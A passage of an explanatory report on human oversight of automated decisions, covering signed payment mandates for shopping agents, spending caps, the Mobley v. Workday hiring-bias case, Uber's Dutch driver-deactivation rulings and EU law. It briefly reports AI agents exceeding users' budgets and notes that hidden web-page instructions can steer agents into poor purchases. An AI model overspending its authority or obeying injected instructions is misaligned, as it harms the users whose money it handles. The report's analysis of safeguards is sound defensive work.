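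Several companies are building systems in which a person makes the decision before the agent acts. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is one of the most detailed. It relies on mandates that carry a digital signature, which only the holder of a key can make but anyone can check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay.

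AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase of gold trainers. With the user away, it would work like this:

1. The agent sets out what it understands the task to be: one pair of the trainers, in a women's size 9, from a named shop, for no more than $200. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no AI model, shows this to the user. The user approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs two "open" mandates. In the sample they expire after an hour.
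2. The agent fills a basket at the shop. The shop signs a record of its contents and the price, $199.
3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that particular basket and presents them with the open ones.
4. The user's digital wallet, or whichever company holds the card details, checks the signatures, the price and the payee. The card network may check them too. If everything matches, the wallet issues a payment token for that purchase.
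5. The shop checks that the basket is the one it signed and that the user's limits allow it. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same basket.
6. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt, which records either success or the reason for refusal.

If the user is present, they approve the finished basket directly. The shop or wallet can also bring an absent user back when it can't tell whether a purchase meets the limits. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), a related standard for online shopping, a shop that has agreed to use mandates must refuse any checkout without one.

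AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. Other companies therefore check the spending limits, using ordinary code whose result the agent cannot change by persuasion. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a study in which agents shopping for a phone substantially exceeded the user's maximum budget about 10% of the time, rising towards 20% with a mid-range budget. A wallet enforcing the same budget through a mandate would have refused those payments.

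The signature is only as trustworthy as the step that produces it. In one version of AP2, the company that supplies the agent signs on the user's behalf, so shops have to trust that the company obtained the user's consent.

Visa and Mastercard each have a scheme for agents that uses tokens in payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for holders of some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cards, according to Reid and colleagues. It lets the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank recognise that an agent made the purchase. Visa Intelligent Commerce provides equivalent infrastructure. Recognising an agent could help a bank apply stricter checks, but it does not show that the cardholder wanted that particular purchase. Showing this requires a record of the user's instructions, such as a checkout mandate.

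### What happens in a dispute

If the user says they never agreed to buy the trainers, an investigator can collect both mandates and both receipts, and confirm that they belong together and that nobody has altered them. These records show what the user approved, what the shop offered and what the agent accepted.

AP2 leaves disputes over who pays outside its scope and offers its records as evidence for whoever decides. That evidence may well help the shop more than the user, because a signed mandate makes it hard for the user to deny authorising the purchase. If the agent bought the wrong thing within its limits, the record would show that everyone had followed the rules.

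Some trading platforms' terms already put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. K99.1FM's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), an article by the comparison site Finder, reviewed five platforms that offer AI trading, including Robinhood and Coinbase, and found that all five do this. Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account and sends a notification for each trade, but it does not supervise the agent. The US scheme that protects customers when a brokerage fails does not cover a trade the customer never intended.

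### The worst case for twenty agents

A company with many agents also needs to know how much they could lose between them before anyone looks. If each has a daily spending cap, the sum is:

largest loss = number of agents × daily cap × days between reviews

Twenty agents, each capped at €5,000 and reviewed once a day, can lose €100,000 between reviews. The table shows how the total for twenty agents changes with the cap and the review interval.

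| Daily cap per agent | Reviewed daily | Every three days | Weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | €20,000 | €60,000 | €140,000 |
| €5,000 | €100,000 | €300,000 | €700,000 |
| €10,000 | €200,000 | €600,000 | €1.4 million |

A company whose reviewer works only on weekdays is in the three-day column every weekend, because nobody looks between Friday's review and Monday's.

Reviewing more than once a day lowers the maximum loss only if the spending cap shrinks with the interval, since an agent could spend its whole allowance in the first minute. If each agent has a cap of €625 every three hours and a review follows each period, the twenty agents could lose at most €12,500 between reviews.

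When the cap resets matters too. If it resets at midnight and the review is at noon, each agent can spend €5,000 just before midnight and another €5,000 just after. The reviewer would then find €200,000 gone. A cap on spending in any 24-hour period avoids this.

The twenty agents will rarely all need their full allowance on the same day. A joint cap of €30,000 would still let six of them spend €5,000 each and reduce the worst case by 70%. The budget limit in AP2 applies to a single mandate, so the company or its bank would have to track the joint total.

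A cap on payments can also leave promises to pay unlimited. If the wholesaler's agent orders cartons on 60 days' credit, it spends nothing today, so it could commit the company to €1 million without reaching the cap. The limit should therefore count orders when suppliers accept them.

These figures are maximum losses, and the final loss depends on how much the company can recover. It might recover much of the money spent by card on returnable goods, but nothing from tokens sent to a stranger. A company could reasonably allow an agent to spend €5,000 a day by card but only €250 a day in irreversible payments.

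### Three ways to slow a deal down

A spending cap limits the damage from bad deals but doesn't identify them. In their August 2026 framework for agents that work across organisations, Reid and colleagues describe several further controls, three of which give people a chance to catch a bad deal. In their example, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The negotiation takes several days, and partway through, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. The supplier is a separate organisation, so the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

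**Review above a threshold** requires a person to approve any purchase over a set value. If 12 of the wholesaler's 600 hourly orders are that large and each takes two minutes to check, the manager spends 24 minutes an hour on them. The other 588 go through without delay. But a large order that arrives after the manager has gone home waits until morning, when the supplier may have sold the stock to someone else.

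**Confirmation by both sides.** Each agent states the terms in a fixed format before either commits. Software can exchange and compare them in seconds, so this control adds the least delay. It could reveal that one agent was pricing by the carton and the other by the pallet. In the server example, though, both agents would have confirmed the same price. The buyer's system would also have to compare that price with the current limit, or ask a person to.

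A **clearance period** delays settlement for a set time so that the buyer or the seller can intervene. A 24-hour period delays even deals with nothing wrong by a day. One reviewer could still check only 5% of the wholesaler's orders, so the extra time is useful mainly if alarms pick out the suspicious ones.

A clearance period also burdens suppliers, since they may have to hold stock for a buyer who then cancels. A buyer could even order from five suppliers and cancel four of the orders. Suppliers would probably ask for a deposit or a higher price in return.

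The case for a clearance period is strongest when settlement is irreversible. An hour's delay on transfers above $1,000 would have given Pash a chance to cancel the one on 22 February. But he would have needed an alert, because he learned of the actual transfer from people who saw it after it went through.

Reid and colleagues also suggest compulsory delays in markets where many agents might react to the same signal at once. The delays would give companies and regulators more time to respond and could reduce the swings. But in a supply chain like the coffee example, a delay might leave agents acting on older sales figures, which could make the swings worse.

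### Within the mandate and still wrong

A purchase can meet every term of a mandate and still be a mistake. The sample mandate would let the agent pay $199 for trainers that another shop sells for $150. By AP2's own account, hidden instructions on a web page could lead an agent to make poor purchases, and the limits would only bound the damage. The user can restrict the mandate to exact products and shops, but must then do much of the shopping themselves.

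Likewise, a limit of $500 per gift would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's accidental transfer but allowed the $320 tip it meant to send, even though Pash thought the story about the uncle was made up.

A signed mandate can also go out of date, like the $20,000 limit on server hardware. Lowering the limit in the company's own system has no effect if the wallet or the supplier still accepts the old mandate. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which shortens the time an outdated one can be used. But a user who buys groceries every week would then have to sign a new mandate every week.

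To avoid that, AP2 lets a user authorise repeated payments. One example in the documentation is a monthly payment that can recur up to 12 times, and another is a total budget of $1,000. A user who set both limits could sign once for the year, but unless they also capped each payment, the agent could spend the whole $1,000 in the first month.

It is unclear how many people will grant agents broad authority to avoid being asked for approval. Most people who set rules in Yan's experiment wanted to be asked before the agent spent money, but they supervised it for only one simulated day. Approval fatigue may change that preference over months of real use, and many Claude Code users already approve some commands in advance. Similarly, if the €5,000 cap keeps blocking a company's legitimate orders, a manager may raise it to €50,000 to stop the interruptions. Twenty agents could then lose up to €1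 million in a day.

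## Workday: software that screens job applicants

When screening software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant bears most of the loss, and the employer may never learn that it turned away a good candidate. The employer therefore has less reason to look for the cause than a company whose AI agent overpays, which bears the loss itself. Mobley v. Workday, a federal lawsuit in California, tests whether the supplier of such software can be liable for discrimination. As of December 2026, the court has ruled on which claims can go ahead and who can join them, but not on whether Workday's software discriminates against anyone.

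### Mobley's complaint

Workday sells software that employers use to collect, process and screen job applications. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarizes Derek Mobley's allegations. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and experience in IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success. One job's requirements matched the work he was already doing as a contractor for the employer offering it. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

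Mobley alleges that Workday's AI recommends some applicants and rejects others, and that its makers trained it on biased data. He adds that some employers require personality tests on which people with depression or anxiety are likely to do worse. When a defendant asks a US judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they support a plausible legal claim. At that stage, the rejection at 1:50 a.m. helped Mobley because it suggested that no person had read his application. It doesn't prove that AI made the decision, since an employer could have set a fixed rule that rejected him at once.

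Workday's position is that it only supplies software and that employers make the decisions.

### A vendor as legal agent

The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an "employment agency" under federal law (Law and the Workplace, 2024). He filed again, adding that Workday was an indirect employer or the employers' legal agent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported all three theories in a brief, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024).

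On 12 July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the legal-agent theory. The federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Lin held that a supplier can be a legal agent if employers have handed it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates or choosing whom to interview. This applies whether the supplier uses people or software.

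She contrasted this with an employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not a legal agent in that case, because the employer chose the rule and the program only applied it. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools take part in the choice.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would require the employer to know. Lin concluded that nobody seemed to be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor could be liable as a legal agent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition similarly fails when the people who understand a machine are not the people who answer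 for it.

Lin rejected Mobley's employment-agency theory for good, because he had not shown that Workday finds candidates for employers. She also dismissed his claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, though he can seek to revive it if evidence of intent emerges. His main remaining claim is disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if no one intended it. He will have to identify the practice and prove that it caused a significant disparity.

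### The collective action

Four more people over 40 joined Mobley, each saying they had made hundreds of applications through Workday with almost no success. In May 2025 Lin allowed the plaintiffs to notify others who might want to join the age claim. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday from 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". People have to opt in to a collective action like this one. The test at this stage is lenient, and Workday could ask Lin to break up the group once both sides had gathered evidence.

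Workday objected that nobody belonged to the group because Workday does not recommend or screen out applicants. Lin pointed to Workday's own description of a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin held that a "low" score could count as a denied recommendation even if the software can't reject anyone by itself. So having a recruiter make the final decision does not defeat the claim at this stage.

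Workday also warned about the size of the case, saying employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period. Lin answered that this figure did not account for the limits on who could join, and that an allegation of widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

More than 15,000 people have since joined the case. By late June 2026, a federal judge had again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). In September, the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that the plaintiffs were also seeking a class action.

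Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. One opposes the proposed classes, which allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday says these classes would cover millions of applicants. The other asks Lin to break up the age group. If she agrees, its members would have to sue individually (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

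In these filings, Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It adds that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each decides which features to turn on. The plaintiffs' statements cover 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, and Workday says they describe the same rejections and silence from both. If that is right, the plaintiffs have a serious problem, because the AI can't have caused rejections where it was switched off. But people who joined a lawsuit over rejections would report them from either group of employers, so a better test would compare the pass rates of older and younger applicants in both groups. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday and others handed over does not include it.

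### The applicants nobody looks at

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for a set of similar jobs. Reading each one for a minute would take nearly 17 hours. Software picks out 80, and a recruiter reads those in an hour and twenty minutes. The applicants belong to two groups, such as people under forty and people over forty.

| | First group | Second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
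| Passed the software | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Pass rate | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| Would pass at an equal rate | 48 | 32 | 80 |

The recruiter sees 60 people from the first group and 20 from the second. The software may have favored the first group, or 750 people from the first group and 250 from the second may have applied and 8% of each passed. The recruiter cannot tell which happened from the 80 applications, however carefully they read them. The recruiter can reject any of the 80 applicants but cannot see the other 920.

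This can happen even if the software only labels applications and rejects no one, because a busy recruiter will start with those marked "strong" and may never open those marked "low".

Reading a sample of the rejected applications would help less than one might expect. Suppose 12 of the second group's 380 rejected applicants were good candidates whom the software wrongly rejected. Someone who read 50 of the 380 applications, chosen at random, would find, on average, one or two of the 12, and those could easily pass for ordinary mistakes.

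### Comparing pass rates

Anyone who has the two pass rates can easily see the disparity, because the second group's rate is half the first group's. US practice often uses an "80% rule", based on EEOC guidelines, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. If the software treated the groups alike, a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times.

A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove discrimination. Suppose the job requires a licence, which 300 applicants in the first group and 100 in the second hold. The software would then have passed 20% of the licensed applicants in each group. The employer should then check whether the job needs the licence, since an unnecessary requirement can disadvantage a group as much as a biased algorithm can.

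If there were 100 applicants instead of 1,000, and six passed from one group and two from the other, the same gap could easily be luck. A small employer might therefore never have enough data to detect a problem that its supplier could find by combining many employers' results. But the supplier may be unable to do this. Workday says its contracts bar it from accessing applicants' confidential personal data, although Lin noted an exception for court orders.

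Auditors also need to know which group each applicant belongs to. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking people for their age and gender in 2021 so that its recruiters could not take either into account. When Jobindex researcher Mesut Kaya and a colleague later wanted to check for gender bias, they had to infer many people's gender from their first names. Employers can avoid this problem by collecting such details separately and showing them only to the auditors. Lin suggested that graduation year or work history could stand in for age, but these proxies will misclassify some people, such as those who graduated late.

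Unlike Knight's staff, an employer usually has time to act on what it finds. It can hold all 920 rejections until somebody has compared the pass rates, which takes minutes, and screen everyone again if the result looks wrong. That person approves the whole batch instead of each applicant. The check has to happen before the employer sends the rejections. One company, Unum, allegedly rejected Mobley at 1:50 a.m., within an hour of his application.

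### How far people follow a biased recommendation

The usual safeguard is a person who reviews the software's suggestions. The University of Washington (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review. The university's researchers ran an experiment to test how well such review works. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in full.

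The experiment involved 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each completed up to four hiring tasks, drawn from 16 occupations. In each task, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and all four were equally qualified. Their names and memberships, such as in a student association, indicated their race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check. Participants who rejected him had to choose either both white candidates and one of the other two, or one white candidate and both of the others.

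Participants did the first task without AI. In the others they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers invented the recommendations but based the moderate bias on how three real AI models had ranked similar résumés. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs such as nurse practitioner.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did |
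|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People followed moderately biased advice almost exactly, whichever group it favoured, and departed slightly from severely biased advice. The results for low-paid jobs were similar, though people departed a little further from the severely biased advice.

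Participants who later called the recommendations unimportant were still influenced by them. Their choices shifted by an average of only 4 percentage points when the recommendations were severely biased in line with common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when the severe bias contradicted those stereotypes. A reviewer may therefore recognise a familiar kind of bias and miss an unfamiliar one.

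Participants who began with an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, seemed to show less bias. According to the university's account, bias dropped by 13% in this group. The evidence for that figure is weak. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Participants' scores on the test also did not predict their choices, so any benefit may come from being reminded of stereotypes.

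The experiment probably overstates how easily software could push an employer into a bad choice. The four main candidates were equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie and didn't make participants' choices worse. A recruiter who sees a much stronger candidate further down the list might well ignore the ranking. Most participants were also not professional recruiters, although hiring experience made no clear difference to the results. But participants could see every candidate, including those the AI had passed over, which the recruiter with 80 applications out of 1,000 cannot do.

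### Evidence from working recruiters

No direct replication appears to have followed, but a study of real recruitment is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs that Jobindex's recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, software suggested 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could review or skip these suggestions, and could then search the database themselves. They contacted about 23 people per job.

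The ratios below are women's chance of being chosen divided by men's, so a ratio of 0.70 means a woman in the database was 70% as likely to be chosen as a man.

| Who chose | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Software alone (its top suggestions) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the suggestions, then searched | 0.85 |

Recruiters who used the software did not simply copy its bias. The ratio was 0.79 among the people they contacted from its list and 0.88 among those they later found in their own searches. Being able to look beyond the list may explain part of the result, and employers could give recruiters the same ability by having them search all applicants before settling on a shortlist.

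Recruiters chose for each job whether to look at the suggestions, often based on the industry or how difficult the job seemed, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect different kinds of jobs. Jobindex also hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, whereas the Washington participants saw names that signalled race. Women were over-represented among the people contacted in 13 of 87 job categories and under-represented in the rest, so an employer should compare pass rates for each type of job as well as overall.

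Kaya and Bogers also describe an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua that complicates the case for better software. Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced ones. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel", and it resembles approval fatigue.

### Recruiters without software

Human recruiters are also biased, so removing the software would not remove the bias. In a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, résumés with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Other research has found that recruiters contact people from immigrant and minority backgrounds 4–19% less often than other citizens. The Danish recruiters who worked without AI only just reached the 80% mark, even though they could not see applicants' names or photos.

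Human recruiters also screen hastily. They spend roughly a minute on each qualified résumé, so Wilson and colleagues gave their participants about that long. The participants showed little racial bias when they worked alone, but people who know that researchers are watching may take more care than a recruiter with hundreds of applications left to read.

Software should therefore have to do better than ordinary recruiters, but it shouldn't have to be perfect. One advantage of software is that an auditor can run the same résumé through it a thousand times under different names and measure the difference, which nobody can do with a recruiter. However, Wilson and colleagues caution that independent audits of hiring software are very rare.

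The drawback is that one fault can affect many employers at once. An applicant can get away from a prejudiced recruiter by applying elsewhere, but may meet the same software there. This is essentially Mobley's theory about his 100 rejections. Workday disputes it, saying that the three features at issue came from two different companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them separately.

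### US rules on automated hiring

The federal laws that Mobley relies on long predate modern AI and treat a biased algorithm like any other hiring practice. Employers therefore have a reason to compare pass rates between groups of applicants, since a disparity can make them liable even if they didn't intend it. An employer can't avoid that liability by handing the screening to a supplier.

States and cities have added their own rules. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills calls this provision the strictest of its kind in any state, but it does not by itself let recruiters see any more of the rejected applicants. In California, Workday has argued that the state's civil rights laws don't apply to the claims against it. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that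 a federal judge called that argument "odd" because it could expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and other countries.

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring the check in the worked example. As adopted, it requires a yearly independent audit that compares how automated hiring tools treat applicants by sex and by race or ethnicity. The audit does not have to cover age, so it could miss the kind of disparity that the 15,000 people in the collective action allege. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or nearly $550,000 for a violation that lasts a year. But a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement of the law.

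Writing for *Brookings*, the researchers who ran the Washington experiment call for regulation that covers unintentional as well as intentional harm, and for funding to assess AI's impact. European law gives some people the right to have a human review an automated decision about them, but the review helps only if the reviewer can see what went wrong.

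## Uber in Amsterdam: human review a court called symbolic

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed each case before closing the account. The court found that, for three of the drivers, Uber had not shown this review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". It therefore treated those closures as fully automated decisions, which EU data protection law largely prohibits.

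### The team in Kraków

That day the court decided three linked cases against Uber and its rival Ola, which a British drivers' union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union, had supported. Metikoš (2023) explains in the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the drivers also wanted to know how the apps matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability of fraud.

The closures began with a program called ERAF, which used dozens of rules to look for several kinds of fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that two members of its risk team in Kraków, Poland, made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they had to consider other facts as well as the software's findings. Uber then sent each driver a message saying that it had closed the account for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the four messages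 gave no details of what the driver had supposedly done.

In 2021, a lower court had found that Uber's human intervention was meaningful. According to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, the court relied on Uber's explanation that two reviewers on a specialised team had to agree before closing an account.

The value of a rule that two people must agree depends on how they work. Suppose each reviewer would recognise 30% of the innocent drivers the software flags. If the two work independently and either can save the account, 51% of those drivers keep their accounts. If the second reviewer just confirms the first one's decision, the figure stays at 30%. If both rely on the software, it could be close to zero.

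### What Uber could not show

On appeal, Uber did not explain how the reviewers had influenced the decisions. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the reviewers spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. Uber had also told users in its privacy notice that it used automated decision-making to deactivate people it found to have committed fraud.

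The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

The court ruled on what Uber had proved, so the ruling does not establish that the reviewers in Kraków never looked beyond the software's findings. But Uber employed them and held the records, so it was reasonable to expect Uber to show what they had done. The finding about the fourth driver seems more generous to the company. An interview shows that a person was involved, but not that the interviewer was willing or able to keep the account open. A company could pass that test by holding brief calls that never change the decision.

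The distinction affected what each driver could find out. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The court limited this right to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. For those, the company had to disclose the factors it considered and their relative weight at an aggregate level, and could not withhold everything as a trade secret. The driver who had been interviewed therefore had no right to an explanation of the software, even though it may have heavily influenced the interviewer. Metikoš criticises this result and prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated.

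In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not given two of the drivers everything the earlier ruling required, and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*, Uber said that it needed to protect trade secrets and that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

### The €825 million fine

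In a separate case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 on 17 August 2026 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and for telling them too little about those decisions. The case began with complaints by 171 French drivers and covers events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

The authority found that Uber's systems temporarily suspended accounts when they detected possible fraud. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples: drivers who appeared to have taken unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and drivers who appeared to have accepted trips they did not intend to complete. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary suspension or, if they persisted, a permanent one. CNIL, the French regulator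 that worked on the case, refers in *Automated decisions* (2026) to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

Uber disputes this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never closed those accounts permanently without human review, and that it had never automated permanent closures. It also called the fine disproportionate, noting that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it doesn't show how many people the case affected. In 2023, Uber failed to prove its claim of human review for three drivers whose accounts it had permanently closed for suspected fraud.

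According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026), Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and no court has given a final decision. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### When a decision is "solely" automated

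Both cases depend on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) divides the main rule of Article 22 into four conditions: there must be a decision, it must have a sole basis, that basis must be automated processing of data, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Closing a driver's account easily meets the last condition, because it ends a contract and cuts off income. Article 22 protects individuals, so a company that supplied cartons could not use it if the wholesaler's AI agent stopped placing orders.

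There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. A company relying on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

The difficult word in Article 22 is "solely". If any human signature took a decision outside the rule, a company could avoid it by paying someone to click "approve". EU guidelines try to prevent this by requiring meaningful intervention from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision. But it remains unclear how far the rule covers largely automated decisions. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a republished older article, notes that most automated systems supplement human judgment and so appear to escape the ban. It also predicted that Article 22 would rarely be applied, like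 the provision it replaced. The fine against Uber makes that prediction look too pessimistic, though the regulator found no human involvement there, which made Article 22 easier to apply.

The EU Court of Justice decided a harder case in December 2023. A German credit agency, SCHUFA, had calculated a person's credit score, and a bank then refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued, in effect, that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time the score was poor.

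The ruling treats the score as the decision. Otherwise, the person might have had no one to ask, because the bank could say that an employee made the final decision and that it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, while SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing. A hiring platform whose "low" label usually leads to rejection could be in a similar position in Europe, even if its customers' recruiters make the final choice.

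The same reasoning might apply to ERAF's fraud signals, although Uber ran both the software and the review team, so there was no legal gap between two companies to close. A court would still have to decide how much reliance is too much, and SCHUFA sets no percentage. A high rate of agreement with the software would not prove too much reliance, just as a high approval rate does not prove careless review. Cases where other evidence contradicts the score would reveal more. If a driver's location record shows that a road on the usual route was closed, and the reviewer still confirms fraud because of a detour, the software probably made the decision.

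### The British test

Britain has put a similar test into law, but with different consequences. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict characteristics such as reliability. Ministers can make regulations defining what counts as meaningful.

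*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that most solely automated decisions are now lawful in Britain by default. The main exception is for decisions that use specially protected data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, the company must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

A company in Uber's position would therefore have less reason to pretend its reviewers were in control. It could admit that software closes accounts and offer a proper review afterwards. That might be more useful to drivers than a symbolic check beforehand, because they would at least know what had happened. But an innocent driver would lose income while waiting for a review that might be no better than the one in Kraków. Ministers could also use their power to define "meaningful" to weaken the test, for instance by deciding that a brief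 look at a summary was enough.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act approaches the matter from the design of the system. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, including many used to recruit, evaluate or dismiss workers. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
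- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The provider, which develops the system, must design it to make this possible. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using it, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together these provisions cover knowledge, sight and power, three of the four conditions for effective oversight, but neither expressly mentions the fourth, time. A regulator could treat time as part of the support a deployer owes its overseers, but a company could also claim to have met every requirement while allowing them ten seconds a case.

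The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are not in force yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. Article 22 already applies, and it also covers simpler software, whereas the AI Act might not apply to a program like ERAF if it only follows rules that people wrote.

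Complying with the AI Act would not settle whether a decision is automated under Article 22 either. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act regulates choices by the provider and deployer, such as warning reviewers about automation bias. A warned reviewer may still accept every recommendation, and in light of SCHUFA the result could be an automated decision.

AI agents fit the Act less well than scoring systems do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens CVs and drafts rejection emails as high-risk, and says it also raises issues under Article 22. But the technical standards that should explain how to comply with Article 14 were still in draft early in 2026, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Gardhouse and colleagues add that many AI agents won't count as high-risk. The wholesaler's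 purchasing agent probably wouldn't, because buying cartons is not on the list of high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider Article 14's approach ill-suited to systems that companies buy so that people don't have to follow each step.

### Who takes the blame

Some lawyers object that such rules turn overseers into liability sponges, who absorb the blame for a system's failures. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that the law requires a person to be present without ensuring that the person can do the job. If legislators assign an overseer a task that people cannot reliably perform, the overseer will almost certainly fail and is the obvious person to blame.

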